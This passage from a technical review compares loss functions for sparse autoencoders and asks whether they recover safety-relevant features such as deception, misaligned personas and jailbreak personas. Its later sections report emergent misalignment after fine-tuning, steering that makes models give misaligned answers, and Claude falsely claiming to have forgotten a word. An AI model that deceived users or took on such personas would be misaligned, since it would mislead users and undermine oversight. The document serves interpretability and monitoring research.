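Gao and colleagues normalise each activation by subtracting the mean of its coordinates and scaling the result to unit length. They do this before encoding and measuring the error, so it changes both the input and the loss. If we ignore the subtraction, $M = I/\lVert x\rVert^2$, so an error of a given size counts for less on a token with a long activation.

Leaving out a feature then increases the loss by the feature's firing rate times the average of $a^2/\lVert x\rVert^2$ over the tokens where it fires. If the feature is perpendicular to the rest of the activation, this ratio is at most 1, so the increase cannot exceed the firing rate.

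This gives B, which is rare and large, less weight relative to A, and barely changes C's. Suppose the rest of the activation always has length 10. Leaving out A adds 0.00099 to the loss, leaving out B adds 0.00009, and leaving out C adds 0.0000038. A now counts 11 times as much as B and 257 times as much as C, and the ratio of A to C is nearly the same as before. C would gain weight relative to A only if it tended to fire on tokens with short activations.

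Subtracting the average coordinate gives zero weight to the direction in which all coordinates are equal. GPT-2 discards that direction too, along with the length of the activation, when it normalises the residual stream before each block. Gao and colleagues' loss therefore roughly measures errors in the information available to the next block.

There is direct evidence that activation length has little effect on some models' predictions. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths, measured by KL divergence.

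### Whitening

Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation, which turns the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into the identity. An SAE that measured its error in the whitened coordinates would have $M = \Sigma^{-1}$.

Whitening would drastically change how much each feature's omission adds to the error. Suppose that features are perpendicular and independent, and that nothing else varies along their directions. The variance along feature $i$ is then $p_i(1-p_i)a_i^2$, which is also the squared error from leaving the feature out once the bias has covered its mean. Whitening divides this error by the variance, so leaving out any feature adds an error of exactly 1, whatever its size $a_i$ or firing rate $p_i$.

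In practice, other content shares each direction. If that content has length 10 and spreads evenly over 2,304 dimensions, it adds a variance of about 0.043 along each feature's direction. Leaving out A or B then adds 0.67 to the loss, and leaving out C adds 0.009. The ratio between A and C is 74 to 1, down from 225 to 1 under squared error with the same bias. But failing to reconstruct a direction that contains only noise adds 1, more than leaving out any of the three features.

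In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) train an SAE that encodes and decodes in whitened coordinates, but they undo the whitening before measuring the error, so $M$ is still the identity. Their method changes the input and the sparsity rule instead.

Whitening changes the effect of the sparsity rule because it changes the units of the codes. If atoms have length one in whitened coordinates, a feature of size $a$ along a direction with standard deviation $\sigma$ gets a code of $a/\sigma$. When the direction carries no other content, this equals $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 3.3 for A and 100 for both B and C. TopK therefore treats B and C equally.

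An L1 penalty has the opposite effect. The best code now minimises $(a - \sigma z)^2 + \lambda z$, so a feature fires only if it is larger than $\lambda/(2\sigma)$. This threshold rises as the variance along the feature's direction falls. Whitening the input and keeping the original error should therefore favour rare features under TopK and high-variance features under L1, at least for isolated features like these.

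Sarawatula and Klindt trained both types on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and scored them on SAEBench:

| Measure | L1 | L1, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Prediction loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Concept detection with one atom | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
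| Targeted removal of a concept | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved concept detection by about 5 points for both L1 and TopK SAEs, and made reconstruction slightly worse. The last two tests switch off the atoms most closely tied to a concept and check that the right classifier changes. Whitening helped L1 SAEs on both tests but made no significant difference to TopK SAEs. The reported 372% gain on targeted removal starts from a score near zero, and the whitened L1 SAEs still did worse than unwhitened TopK SAEs.

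Sarawatula and Klindt attribute the gains to the shape of the training problem. In a two-dimensional simulation, they scored every pair of atom directions on a fine grid. The dictionary with the sparsest codes matched the true one only after whitening. The simulation had only as many features as dimensions, so it doesn't test whether the explanation holds under superposition. They acknowledge that whitening may lead the SAE to devote capacity to noise.

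### Weighting the coordinates

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss but not the input. It multiplies each coordinate of the residual by its own weight $\gamma_i$, so $M$ is diagonal with entries $\gamma_i^2$.

They start from the observation that an SAE reconstructs the activation, while the researcher wants the features. They argue that coordinates in which many features interfere should count for less. Nobody knows which coordinates those are, so they use variance as a guide, assuming that high variance indicates fewer overlapping features. They weight coordinate $i$ by $\gamma_i = s_i^\alpha$, where $s_i$ is its variance.

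With $\alpha = 1$, an error in a coordinate of variance 4 counts 16 times as much as the same error in a coordinate of variance 1, whereas the whitened loss would count it a quarter as much. Cui and colleagues' $M$ therefore gives more weight to high-variance coordinates, the opposite of $\Sigma^{-1}$.

The paper tests the weights on TopK SAEs for all 12 layers of Pythia-160M. In every layer, setting $\alpha = 1$ made a language model's descriptions of the atoms better at predicting when the atoms fired. The gain ranged from 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points and averaged 3.8. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the average gain was about 1.4 points. The exact weights are unclear, because the paper describes $s_i$ in these runs as the variance of an SAE latent, but its loss needs one weight per input coordinate.

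A better description score doesn't show that the dictionary covers more features. If the weights follow coordinate variance, they could make massive activations dominate even more, since a coordinate with 100 times the usual variance would get 10,000 times the usual weight.

One of the paper's examples shows a failure that no choice of $M$ can repair. Two features point in opposite directions and are active in amounts 1.0 and 0.8, so they add up to 0.2 in the direction of the first. The SAE gives the first feature a code of 0.2 and the second a code of zero. Both codes are wrong, but the reconstruction is perfect, so there is no error for $M$ to reweight.

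### Changing only the encoder

Naihin and Stambler leave the loss and the decoder alone and change how atoms compete. In an ordinary encoder, an atom's score is an inner product, so doubling the length of an activation doubles the score of every atom, apart from the biases. They replace it with

$$e^{b}\,\lVert x\rVert^{\alpha}\cos(x, w_i) + b_{\mathrm{enc},i},$$

where $x$ is the activation after subtracting the decoder bias and $w_i$ holds atom $i$'s encoder weights. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary score up to a constant, and with $\alpha = 0$ only the direction matters. The SAE learns $\alpha$ during training, either once for the whole dictionary or separately for each atom.

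The experiments used BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 atoms, trained on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. The ordinary and cosine-scored SAEs both explained about 77% of the variance, but the accuracy of detecting concepts with a single atom rose from 66.7% to 81.3% when each atom had its own exponent. Those exponents averaged 0.08, and none exceeded 0.5.

The dictionaries differed much more than their reconstruction scores did. Most of the ordinary SAE's atoms had no counterpart in the cosine-scored SAE, and 86% of those atoms' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest activation norms. About 87% of the gap in concept detection came from features that only the cosine-scored SAE learned.

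Naihin and Stambler also tried changing only the loss, which helps separate its effect from the encoder's. They reweighted tokens so that long and short activations produced gradients of equal size, which is close to what per-token normalisation does to the loss. This closed between 1.9% and 6.8% of the gap. If the result carries over to other SAEs, the main benefit of normalising tokens may come from fairer competition between atoms rather than from the change in $M$.

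The cosine-scored SAE's advantage has limits. About a fifth of the atoms in each type of SAE were judged interpretable from written descriptions. The ordinary SAE was 3.5 points better at detecting sentiment, where vector length may carry useful information. The cosine-scored SAE led by only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B. Its lead disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use an older kind of normalisation.

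### The coordinates in which the features were made

With real activations it is hard to tell which $M$ is right, because the features are unknown. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studies a case where the stretching has a known cause. A model's last step multiplies its final activation by a matrix called the readout to produce logits. These are the scores that determine the probability of each possible output. The readout stretches some directions more than others, by factors the paper calls gains.

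If $e_j$ is the error along direction $j$ before the readout and $\sigma_j$ is that direction's gain, the squared error in the logits is

$$\sum_j \sigma_j^2 e_j^2 .$$

If one direction has a gain of 100 and another has a gain of 1, an error in the first counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error in the second. Xiao and Wilson compare SAEs trained on logits with SAEs trained after removing the gains. Each set of coordinates converts exactly into the other, so both carry the same information, and any difference must come from how the SAE learns.

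Xiao and Wilson's main synthetic test uses 16 known unit-length features in eight dimensions. They generate sparse combinations of these features, apply the gains, and train TopK SAEs. To score recovery, they match each atom to a known feature and average the cosine similarities.

| Largest gain divided by smallest | Recovery with gains | Recovery with gains removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
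| 3 | 0.855 | 0.913 |
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.913 |
| 30 | 0.633 | 0.913 |
| 100 | 0.506 | 0.913 |

The right-hand column is constant because removing the gains returns the same data each time. At a ratio of 100, removing them raises recovery from 0.506 to 0.913.

It would be easy to conclude that one should always remove the gains, but a second experiment reverses the result. Xiao and Wilson kept the ratio at 100 and changed the coordinates in which they generated the features, using shorter training and fewer samples:

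| Where the features were generated | Recovery with gains | Recovery with gains removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the readout | 0.503 | 0.836 |
| In the logits | 0.836 | 0.482 |

When the features have length one in the logits, removing the gains distorts them. The best scores are identical because both matched cases give the SAE the same data. The result depends on whether $M$ measures error in the coordinates where the features are of comparable size, and a researcher can't identify those coordinates from the gains alone.

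Xiao and Wilson correctly predicted which coordinates would do better in all 36 comparisons, covering three runs in each of 12 new synthetic settings. They used only the angles between samples, the covariance and the number of active features. Whitening was better than gain removal at activating the correct features in 34 of the 36, which suggests that removing the gains is often not enough.

They also separated the effect of the loss from that of the input. With features generated before the readout and a ratio of 100, recovery was 0.484 after ordinary training on scaled data. Undoing the gains only in the loss raised it to 0.628, and undoing them in the input and output as well raised it to 0.818. Correcting $M$ alone therefore gave about 43% of the improvement. Part of the reason may be that TopK compares codes, which are in the scaled units when atoms have length one in the scaled coordinates.

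On real language models, each loss usually did better on its own measure. Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs for three small models on three text datasets at two sparsity levels. Removing the gains gave better reconstruction of the original activation in all 18 settings, while training on logits gave better reconstruction of the logits in 17.

An ordinary SAE on the final activation doesn't have the gains. In one setting with the model SmolLM2, the fraction of the activation's variance explained was 0.543 for training on logits, 0.640 with the gains removed and 0.639 for an ordinary SAE. Better reconstruction in the chosen coordinates did not produce better concept detectors. In all 18 settings, single raw coordinates detected labels such as emotions better than the average SAE atom chosen for the task.

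Training time may also explain some of the difference between coordinates. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5, where the model could choose only among six labels, the lead in variance explained from removing the gain shrank from 0.0198 after 60 passes through the data to 0.0016 after 1,000.

### Scoring the model's predictions

A more ambitious approach lets the model itself decide which errors matter. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, insert the SAE's reconstruction into the model, as in the usual downstream test, and train the SAE to bring the new predictions $\hat{y}$ close to the original predictions $y$. Their end-to-end loss is

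$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\sum_i z_i ,$$

where $\phi$ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. The language model stays frozen and only the SAE learns. The encoder's input is unchanged, and the loss no longer asks for an accurate activation at all.

For small errors this is another case of $r^\top M r$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. An error $r$ on a single token changes that token's logits by about $Jr$, and the KL divergence is approximately

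$$\tfrac12\, r^\top J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(y) - yy^\top\right)J\, r .$$

$M$ now depends on the token in two ways. The derivatives in $J$ measure how strongly each direction affects the logits, and the middle matrix measures how much the probabilities change when the logits do. Suppose only two next words are possible, and an error shifts the difference between their logits by a small amount. The penalty for that error is about 25 times as large when the model gives each word a probability of 50% as when it gives one of them 99%. A researcher could in principle train on this quadratic form directly, using gradients, but SAE residuals are often too large for the approximation to be accurate.

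Under this loss, C could get an atom before A if an error along C's direction affected predictions more than 250 times as much as an equal error along A's. Representing a massive activation would still have some value, because models depend on its presence. But ignoring its small variations would add almost nothing to the loss, so in principle a single constant could represent it.

In a second version, Braun and colleagues add the squared error at all later layers. They were concerned that an SAE could reproduce the right predictions by sending the wrong signals through the network. They trained all three types on GPT-2 Small and compared three SAEs from layer 6 that raised the model's prediction loss by similar amounts:

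| Training loss | Active atoms per token | Live atoms | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed fewer than half as many active atoms as the ordinary SAE. At equal sparsity, both end-to-end versions raised the prediction loss less than 45% as much as it did. Giving the ordinary SAE more atoms or twice as much data made no noticeable difference. Training an end-to-end SAE took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training an ordinary one.

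An end-to-end SAE has an advantage on this score because it was trained on nearly the same quantity. Braun and colleagues reply that explaining the model's performance is the goal, so optimising for it directly is reasonable. But as they had feared, the pure version reconstructed activations at later layers much less accurately, and two runs from different random starting points learned quite different atoms, which suggests that many dictionaries lead to the same predictions.

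Adding the later layers mostly fixed both problems. The resulting SAEs learned similar atoms from run to run, and their errors in the last layers were close to those of ordinary SAEs. At equal sparsity, their atoms were about as interpretable as ordinary ones. The atoms also pointed in more varied directions, which suggests that fewer of them were slight variations of the same feature.

### How little training it takes

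Later work suggests that much of this improvement needs very little end-to-end training. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on squared error, then switched to a mixture of squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. Karvonen rescaled the KL term in each batch to equal the squared error, so that the two contributed equally and the balance with any sparsity penalty stayed the same.

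This cut the rise in prediction loss by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, the short version matched or beat training on the mixture throughout, in about half the time, when 40, 80 or 160 atoms were active per token. With 20 active atoms, it did worse and had not finished converging.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adjusts the language model to suit a finished SAE. Karvonen found that this also reduced the prediction loss, as did adding a small linear correction after the SAE. Combining the methods gave little extra benefit, so they seem to correct the same error.

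A rank-2 correction, which can adjust a linear map only through two directions, achieved more than half the benefit of fine-tuning the whole SAE. A change this small could not add thousands of missing features. It seems instead to have removed a shared distortion that squared error had left in place because it was small in length, even though it harmed predictions.

Short fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has discovered new features, especially rare ones. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000, as C does, would appear only about 2,500 times in 25 million tokens. In Karvonen's SAEBench results, L1 SAEs improved at detecting concepts and at separating related attributes, such as a city's country and its language, but got worse at removing spurious correlations.

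### Which errors do the damage

Gurnee (2024) replaced a model's activations with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. The SAE's errors harmed the model's predictions more than random errors of equal size, as Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) recount in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. This suggests that predictions depend more on some directions than others, so the size of an error isn't enough to predict the damage.

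One explanation is that random errors are unusually harmless. Suppose predictions depend equally on 200 directions out of 2,000 and not at all on the others. A random error has only a tenth of its squared length in those 200 directions, so an error of the same size confined to them would do ten times the damage.

Follow-up studies support this reading. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared when researchers moved each activation along the difference between two random activations. Real activations vary in those directions, so the model is more likely to use them. Gurnee's result is therefore good evidence that squared error measures damage poorly, but not good evidence that SAEs make an unusual kind of mistake.

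Engels and colleagues also studied the reconstruction errors of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They used a linear map to predict each error from the original activation, skipping the first 200 tokens of each text, which also excluded massive activations on the first token. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the errors, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. In most layers, a linear function of the activation also predicted the squared length of the error well.

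A missing feature should make part of the SAE's error linearly predictable from the activation. If the SAE has no atom for direction $f$, the missing part is roughly the activation's projection onto $f$, which is a linear function of the activation. The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if wider SAEs learned more of the missing features.

The remaining, nonlinear part, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, provided sparsity was fixed. An SAE trained on this part reconstructed its target less accurately and learned less interpretable atoms than an SAE trained on the linear part. Finding better codes for the existing atoms barely reduced the nonlinear error. A different $M$ can change which features go missing, but these results give little reason to expect it to remove this error.

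Both parts of the residual damaged predictions in proportion to their size, so neither part that squared error penalises is harmless. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so widening the dictionary does not quickly fix the worst cases.

### Information the model holds but doesn't use

The main objection to output-based losses is that they can discard features the model represents. If a feature has no effect on predictions in the training text, then $f^\top M f$ is zero on every token where it fires, so leaving it out does not increase the loss, however large it is or however often it fires.

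Suppose a feature of size 5 fires on 1% of tokens, but the model uses it only to answer a kind of question that comes up once in a million tokens. Leaving the feature out adds 0.25 to the average squared error, two and a half times as much as leaving out A. If leaving it out also raises the KL divergence by 1 on those rare tokens, it adds only 0.000001 to the average end-to-end loss. A researcher who used the end-to-end loss to find out what the model was keeping track of would therefore probably never see this feature.

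Braun and colleagues accept this consequence by defining a feature as functionally important if it helps to explain the network's behaviour on the training distribution. In GPT-2 Small, they found a direction of low functional importance that the ordinary SAE represented faithfully and the end-to-end SAE with later layers did not. They count the removal of such directions as a benefit, which it is if the aim is a short account of how the model predicts ordinary text.

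The objection applies only to features that are active in the text but have little or no effect on what the model predicts there. If the model uses a feature at later positions, an end-to-end loss that compares predictions across the whole passage will count that use. A feature that never fires in the training text has no effect on any loss, including squared error.

Choosing text in which the model has to use the information would help, but only if the researcher knows what to look for. Karvonen's mixture offers more general protection, because the squared-error term gives every direction some weight. That weight would be enough to preserve the feature of size 5 if atoms were reasonably plentiful, but it would do little for an unused feature as rare and moderate in size as C, because omitting C added only 0.0004 to the squared error.

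## Whether safety-relevant features are large, rare or neither

Safety researchers want to know when a model represents things like deception, harmful intent or a malicious persona. A loss that gives more weight to outliers could help them find such features if the features fire rarely on the SAE's training text, are large when they fire, and are not already merged into broader atoms.

Whether emphasising large errors helps depends on all of these assumptions. If the features fire often, squared error may recover them anyway. If they are rare but of ordinary size, they resemble feature C, and emphasising large errors would barely help recover them. If a broader atom already contains them, the dictionary has to separate them from the rest of that atom, which is a different problem.

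### How often they fire

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing public SAEs and transcoders, lists each atom's firing rate as its "density". One atom in a transcoder for Google's Gemma 3 27B makes words such as "deception" and "lying" more likely, and fires on 0.135% of tokens in chat data. An atom that makes "lie" and "liar" more likely, in an SAE with 16,384 atoms, fires on 0.54% of tokens in the Pile, a large collection of text. An early-layer atom that makes "lie" less likely has a rate of only 0.003%, but it also makes the German word "liegen" (to lie down or be located) less likely, so it may have nothing to do with deception.

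The first two atoms fire far less often than A, which fires on 10% of tokens, but 13 and 54 times as often as C. Both deception atoms would also fire more often than the average atom in their dictionaries if 50 atoms were active per token. The average firing rate is the number of active atoms per token divided by the total number of atoms, which would be about 0.02% in the transcoder, with its roughly 262,000 atoms, and 0.3% in the SAE.

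Three atoms are too few to generalise from, and the sample is also biased because only features with an atom have a firing rate to look up. If squared error leaves out the rarest safety features, Neuronpedia will be missing them too.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives some indirect evidence about rarer concepts. Its dictionary of about a million atoms has atoms for insecure code, sycophantic praise and secrecy. Its examples for backdoors, biological weapons, scam emails and treacherous turns come from a larger dictionary of 34 million atoms. The paper also gives a rule linking a concept's frequency to the number of live atoms. Under that rule, a concept has an even chance of getting its own atom if it is mentioned roughly once per million tokens for the smaller dictionary, or once per 12 million for the larger.

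These examples show that a dictionary trained with squared error can recover safety-related concepts if it is wide enough. They don't show that biological weapons come up only once in 12 million tokens, because the smaller dictionary may also have an atom for them. The rule also counts mentions of a word, whereas an atom can fire on many tokens around each mention.

Misaligned personas may be more common than one would expect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied models that start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. They applied an SAE with 2.1 million atoms to OpenAI's GPT-4o and found the ten atoms that most strongly controlled this behaviour. The strongest activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and several others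 activate on sarcasm.

Many of the ten represent a property of a long passage instead of a particular word, which raises their firing rate. Suppose villains' speeches make up 0.1% of the training tokens. An atom that fires on half the tokens in these speeches has a firing rate of 0.05%. An atom for a word that appears only in these speeches, and makes up 1% of their tokens, has a rate of 0.001%.

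Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this work to four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They looked for atoms that made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers when they steered it by adding a multiple of the atom to its activations. Across 23 such atoms, firing rate did not significantly predict how much misalignment an atom caused (correlation 0.17, p = 0.43). With so few atoms, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.54.

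Some atoms seem to respond to ordinary language. One is named "Taboo Content Framing", but its automatic description mentions high-frequency function words. Steering with it made 8.75% of answers misaligned. Atoms that fine-tuning suppresses can matter too. In a misaligned Gemma 2 9B, amplifying one such atom, for polite expressions of uncertainty, cut the misalignment rate from 27.5% to 1.25%.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a similar atom, which responds most strongly to instructional and explanatory text. Its activation fell more than any other atom's when models became misaligned, and amplifying it brought misalignment below 1%. So a feature can matter for safety because it supports good behaviour. Such features may be common, since explanatory text is not unusual.

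### How large they are

There is much less evidence about size. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports steering in multiples of an atom's largest observed activation, such as five times the maximum for insecure code. These multiples don't give the length of the atom's usual contribution, which determines how much it affects the reconstruction loss. The L1 penalty used in training implies only a weak lower limit on that length, because a feature can exceed the penalty's threshold and still be a small fraction of the activation's length.

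The steering strengths in Vetter and colleagues' experiments are also a poor measure of how large a feature's contribution normally is. They used strengths of up to 4 in Llama 3.1 8B and up to 8,000 in Gemma 3 27B. The ranges differ partly because the SAEs' atoms differ in length. They chose these artificial additions for their effect on the output, and the model may never produce a contribution that large by itself.

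Vetter and colleagues also ranked a million web documents by each atom's average activation. The average fell by a factor of 3 to 15 between the top 1,000 documents and the top 30,000. This could mean that the feature is occasionally very large, or that the atom fires on more tokens in the top documents. Only the first explanation would support a loss that emphasises large errors.

A feature that strongly affects the model's answer also need not be large. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives an example in which Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The researchers turned off each active atom in turn and measured the effect on the answer. An atom for California was among the five most important but only the 97th most active, and just three of the ten most active atoms were among the ten most important. The researchers call this example somewhat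 cherry-picked, and it doesn't involve deception, but it is a good reason not to infer a feature's size from its importance.

The missing measurement matters a great deal. Take the deception atom that fires on 0.135% of tokens, and suppose that its firing rate equals that of the underlying feature. The table gives the price of leaving that feature out, divided by the price of leaving out A, with a background residual of length 5 and a positive tilt of $t = 0.01$:

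| Size of the deception feature | Unsquared norm | Squared error | Positive tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 8.6 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 3.5 | 12 | 2,500 |

When the deception feature has size 2, all three losses make A about 20 times as valuable as it. At size 30, the deception feature is worth more than A under all three losses, and thousands of times more under the tilt. The choice of loss matters most near size 8.6, where it can decide which of the two features gets the last atom.

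A researcher can easily measure the size of an existing atom by multiplying its code by the length of its decoder vector and averaging the result over the tokens where it fires, though an L1 penalty makes this estimate slightly too low. Estimating a missing feature requires labelled examples. Subtracting the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it gives an approximate direction and length, provided the two sets of text are otherwise similar.

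### When a broader atom already covers the concept

Small dictionaries often have some atom for a safety-related concept. One SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B has about 16,000 atoms, and Neuronpedia lists one for deception and misinformation. The dictionary Vetter and colleagues used for the same layer has about 131,000 atoms, including one for luring someone into a trap, one for clandestine operations and one for grandiose declarations about power. Steering with the trap atom made at most 7% of answers misaligned, compared with 36% for the power atom.

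Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, are a closer comparison. They often ask the model to play an unrestricted character. At layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, a small dictionary on Neuronpedia has an atom whose description covers adopting a forbidden persona, providing content the model should decline, and behaving harmfully. Vetter and colleagues' dictionary for that layer has 16 times as many atoms, including one for a harmful jailbreak persona and another for jailbreak requests. Steering with the persona atom produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 12% for the request atom.

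A safety monitor needs to distinguish a jailbreak request from the model's compliance, because users constantly attempt jailbreaks and a model has to recognise an attempt in order to refuse it. If one atom covers both, a researcher can learn little from its activity about whether the model is about to misbehave. These comparisons rest on automatic descriptions, so they don't prove that the small dictionary merged the two features, though one would expect a shortage of atoms to have that effect.

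*Scaling Monosemanticity* documents the same process for a neutral concept. A single San Francisco atom in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two atoms in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A group of earthquake atoms in the two larger dictionaries has no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Widening a dictionary can therefore split a broad concept and add a missing one.

A loss that favours outliers would help with merged features only if the part that needs its own atom leaves a large error. That error may be small if a broad atom already reconstructs most of the activation on the tokens where the feature is active. For example, if a broad deception atom reconstructs 9 units of a more specific feature of size 10, giving the specific feature its own atom would remove an error of 1, so the loss would fall only as much as it would from recovering a separate feature of size 1.

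### Where supervised probes do better

A researcher who can collect labelled examples of a concept may not need an SAE to detect it. The usual alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from the examples which direction in the activations indicates the concept.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) summarise two large comparisons from 2025 in *Position*, a paper on when SAEs are useful. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B across 113 tasks, such as recognising basketball players or happy tweets. Classifiers that used SAE codes did not outperform classifiers that used the original activations, even when examples were scarce, the labels contained errors, or one class was much rarer than the other. Wu and colleagues tested the detection of 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B and found that four simpler methods, including linear classifiers and asking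 a language model directly, beat SAEs. In response to these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

The formula for the error added by omitting a feature helps explain why a probe can find what an SAE misses. Suppose other content has length 10 and spreads evenly over 2,304 dimensions. Its standard deviation along C's direction is then about 0.2. Since C has size 2, tokens with C lie almost ten standard deviations from the rest, and a probe with a good estimate of the direction could separate them almost perfectly. Yet leaving C out of the SAE's dictionary adds only 0.0004 to the squared error.

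A probe's accuracy depends on how well the best direction separates examples with the concept from those without it, while an SAE's reconstruction loss depends on how much of the total error the concept accounts for. Labelled datasets also tend to include many examples of a rare concept. If half the examples contain C, then C is 5,000 times as common in the probe's training data as in ordinary text.

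In GPT-2, for example, Makelov and colleagues could estimate the directions for repeated names from labelled sentences, but SAEs rarely learned atoms for them.

Peng and colleagues explain the poor detection results by pointing out that a reconstruction contains less information about the token than the original activation. That explanation is reasonable, but an SAE can discard information without discarding the part that a given task needs. The poor results could also arise because the dictionary spreads the concept over many atoms or because the encoder fails to activate the right one.

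A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can fail to recover a concept in two ways, which one could distinguish by training the same probe on the original activations, the reconstructions, the residuals and a few selected codes. If the probe works on the original activations and the residuals but not on the reconstructions, the SAE has left the concept out. If it works on the reconstructions but not on the selected codes, the SAE has kept the information without isolating it in those codes. Changing the reconstruction loss is a reasonable fix for the first problem but may not help with the second.

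### Loss, data or width

An SAE may leave out a concept because of its loss, because it has too few atoms, or because the concept is too rare in the training text. These explanations overlap. Under squared error, the SAE recovers a feature only if leaving it out would raise the average error by more than a cut-off, which depends on the number of atoms.

There is fairly direct evidence that a dictionary's width affects which concepts it covers. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found atoms for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Larger dictionaries consistently covered rarer concepts. All three dictionaries used the same loss function, so the comparison doesn't show whether another loss would have covered more at the same width.

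The behaviour that safety researchers want to monitor may be absent from an SAE's training data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained its SAEs without any text formatted as user-assistant conversations, yet some atoms still worked in conversations. For example, when a user asked Claude to forget a word, Claude said that it had, although a model of this kind can't do that. An atom for internal conflict was active just before that reply, and amplifying it made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget.

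Examples like this support the hope that the feature an SAE learns from stories and discussions about deception also fires when the model itself deceives. But a model may use one feature to recognise a liar in a novel and another when it is misleading its user. If the second feature almost never fires on web text, no choice of reconstruction loss will recover it from that text.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, changed the SAE's training data to interpret a reward model, which scores possible answers so that developers can train a language model to prefer the better ones. Because safety-related text was scarce, they first trained the SAE on 100 million tokens of general web text, then continued training it on a smaller set of safe and unsafe responses. Both stages minimised squared error. The second stage works the same way as training specialised SAEs, by making the features of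 interest fire more often.

They selected 32 safety-related atoms from the resulting dictionary and used them to choose which training examples to alter. Reversing the labels of a few of those examples made new reward models much worse at judging safety but hardly affected their scores on ordinary chat. The atoms were therefore useful without any change to the loss. Comparing these atoms with those from an SAE trained only through the first stage would show how much the safety data contributed.

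Makelov and colleagues found that shrinking a group of features makes SAEs recover fewer of them, which is the best evidence that the loss matters. This finding does not support a loss that favours outliers, because such a loss would give even less weight to small features. Changing the encoder can also matter more than changing the loss, as it did in Naihin and Stambler's experiments.

A clean experiment would vary one factor at a time. If a deception atom appears when the dictionary is wider but the text is the same, width was a limitation. If it appears at the original width after training on more conversations about deception, the data was a limitation. Showing that the loss was a limitation would require the atom to appear when only the loss changed, ideally in several runs, since a different random starting point can also produce different atoms. If more than one of these changes works,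 the researcher could choose the easiest, which would often be to change the data, because that needs neither a larger dictionary nor a guess about the feature's size.

### What fine-tuning changes

Model diffing compares a model before and after further training to find out what changed inside it. Wang and colleagues ran both versions on the same prompts and ranked atoms by how much their average activation rose. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes this as the first of two steps, followed by steering to test the selected atoms.

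The first step ranks atoms by the change in their average activation, so it can favour small changes in common atoms over large changes in rare ones. An atom's average activation is its firing rate times its average code when active. Suppose fine-tuning raises a common atom's code from 5 to 5.1 on half of all tokens, and makes a deception atom that never fired before fire with a code of 10 on one token in 1,000. The common atom's average rises by 0.05 and the deception atom's by only 0.01, so the common atom ranks higher even though the deception atom may be the more important discovery.

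The size of an atom's shift was a poor guide to its importance. Wang and colleagues' ten atoms ranked between 10th and 573rd by increase in activation, so a researcher who tested only the first 50 would have missed most of them. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between an atom's rank and its effect when they steered with it. Gemma 3's atom for a harmful jailbreak persona ranked between 87th and 120th, depending on the fine-tuning data, yet had the strongest effect. An atom for sarcastic asides ranked between 24th and 32nd but caused much less misalignment.

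Shi and colleagues' score for safety atoms has a similar bias. Let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be an atom's total activation on preferred and rejected responses. The score is

$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C},$$

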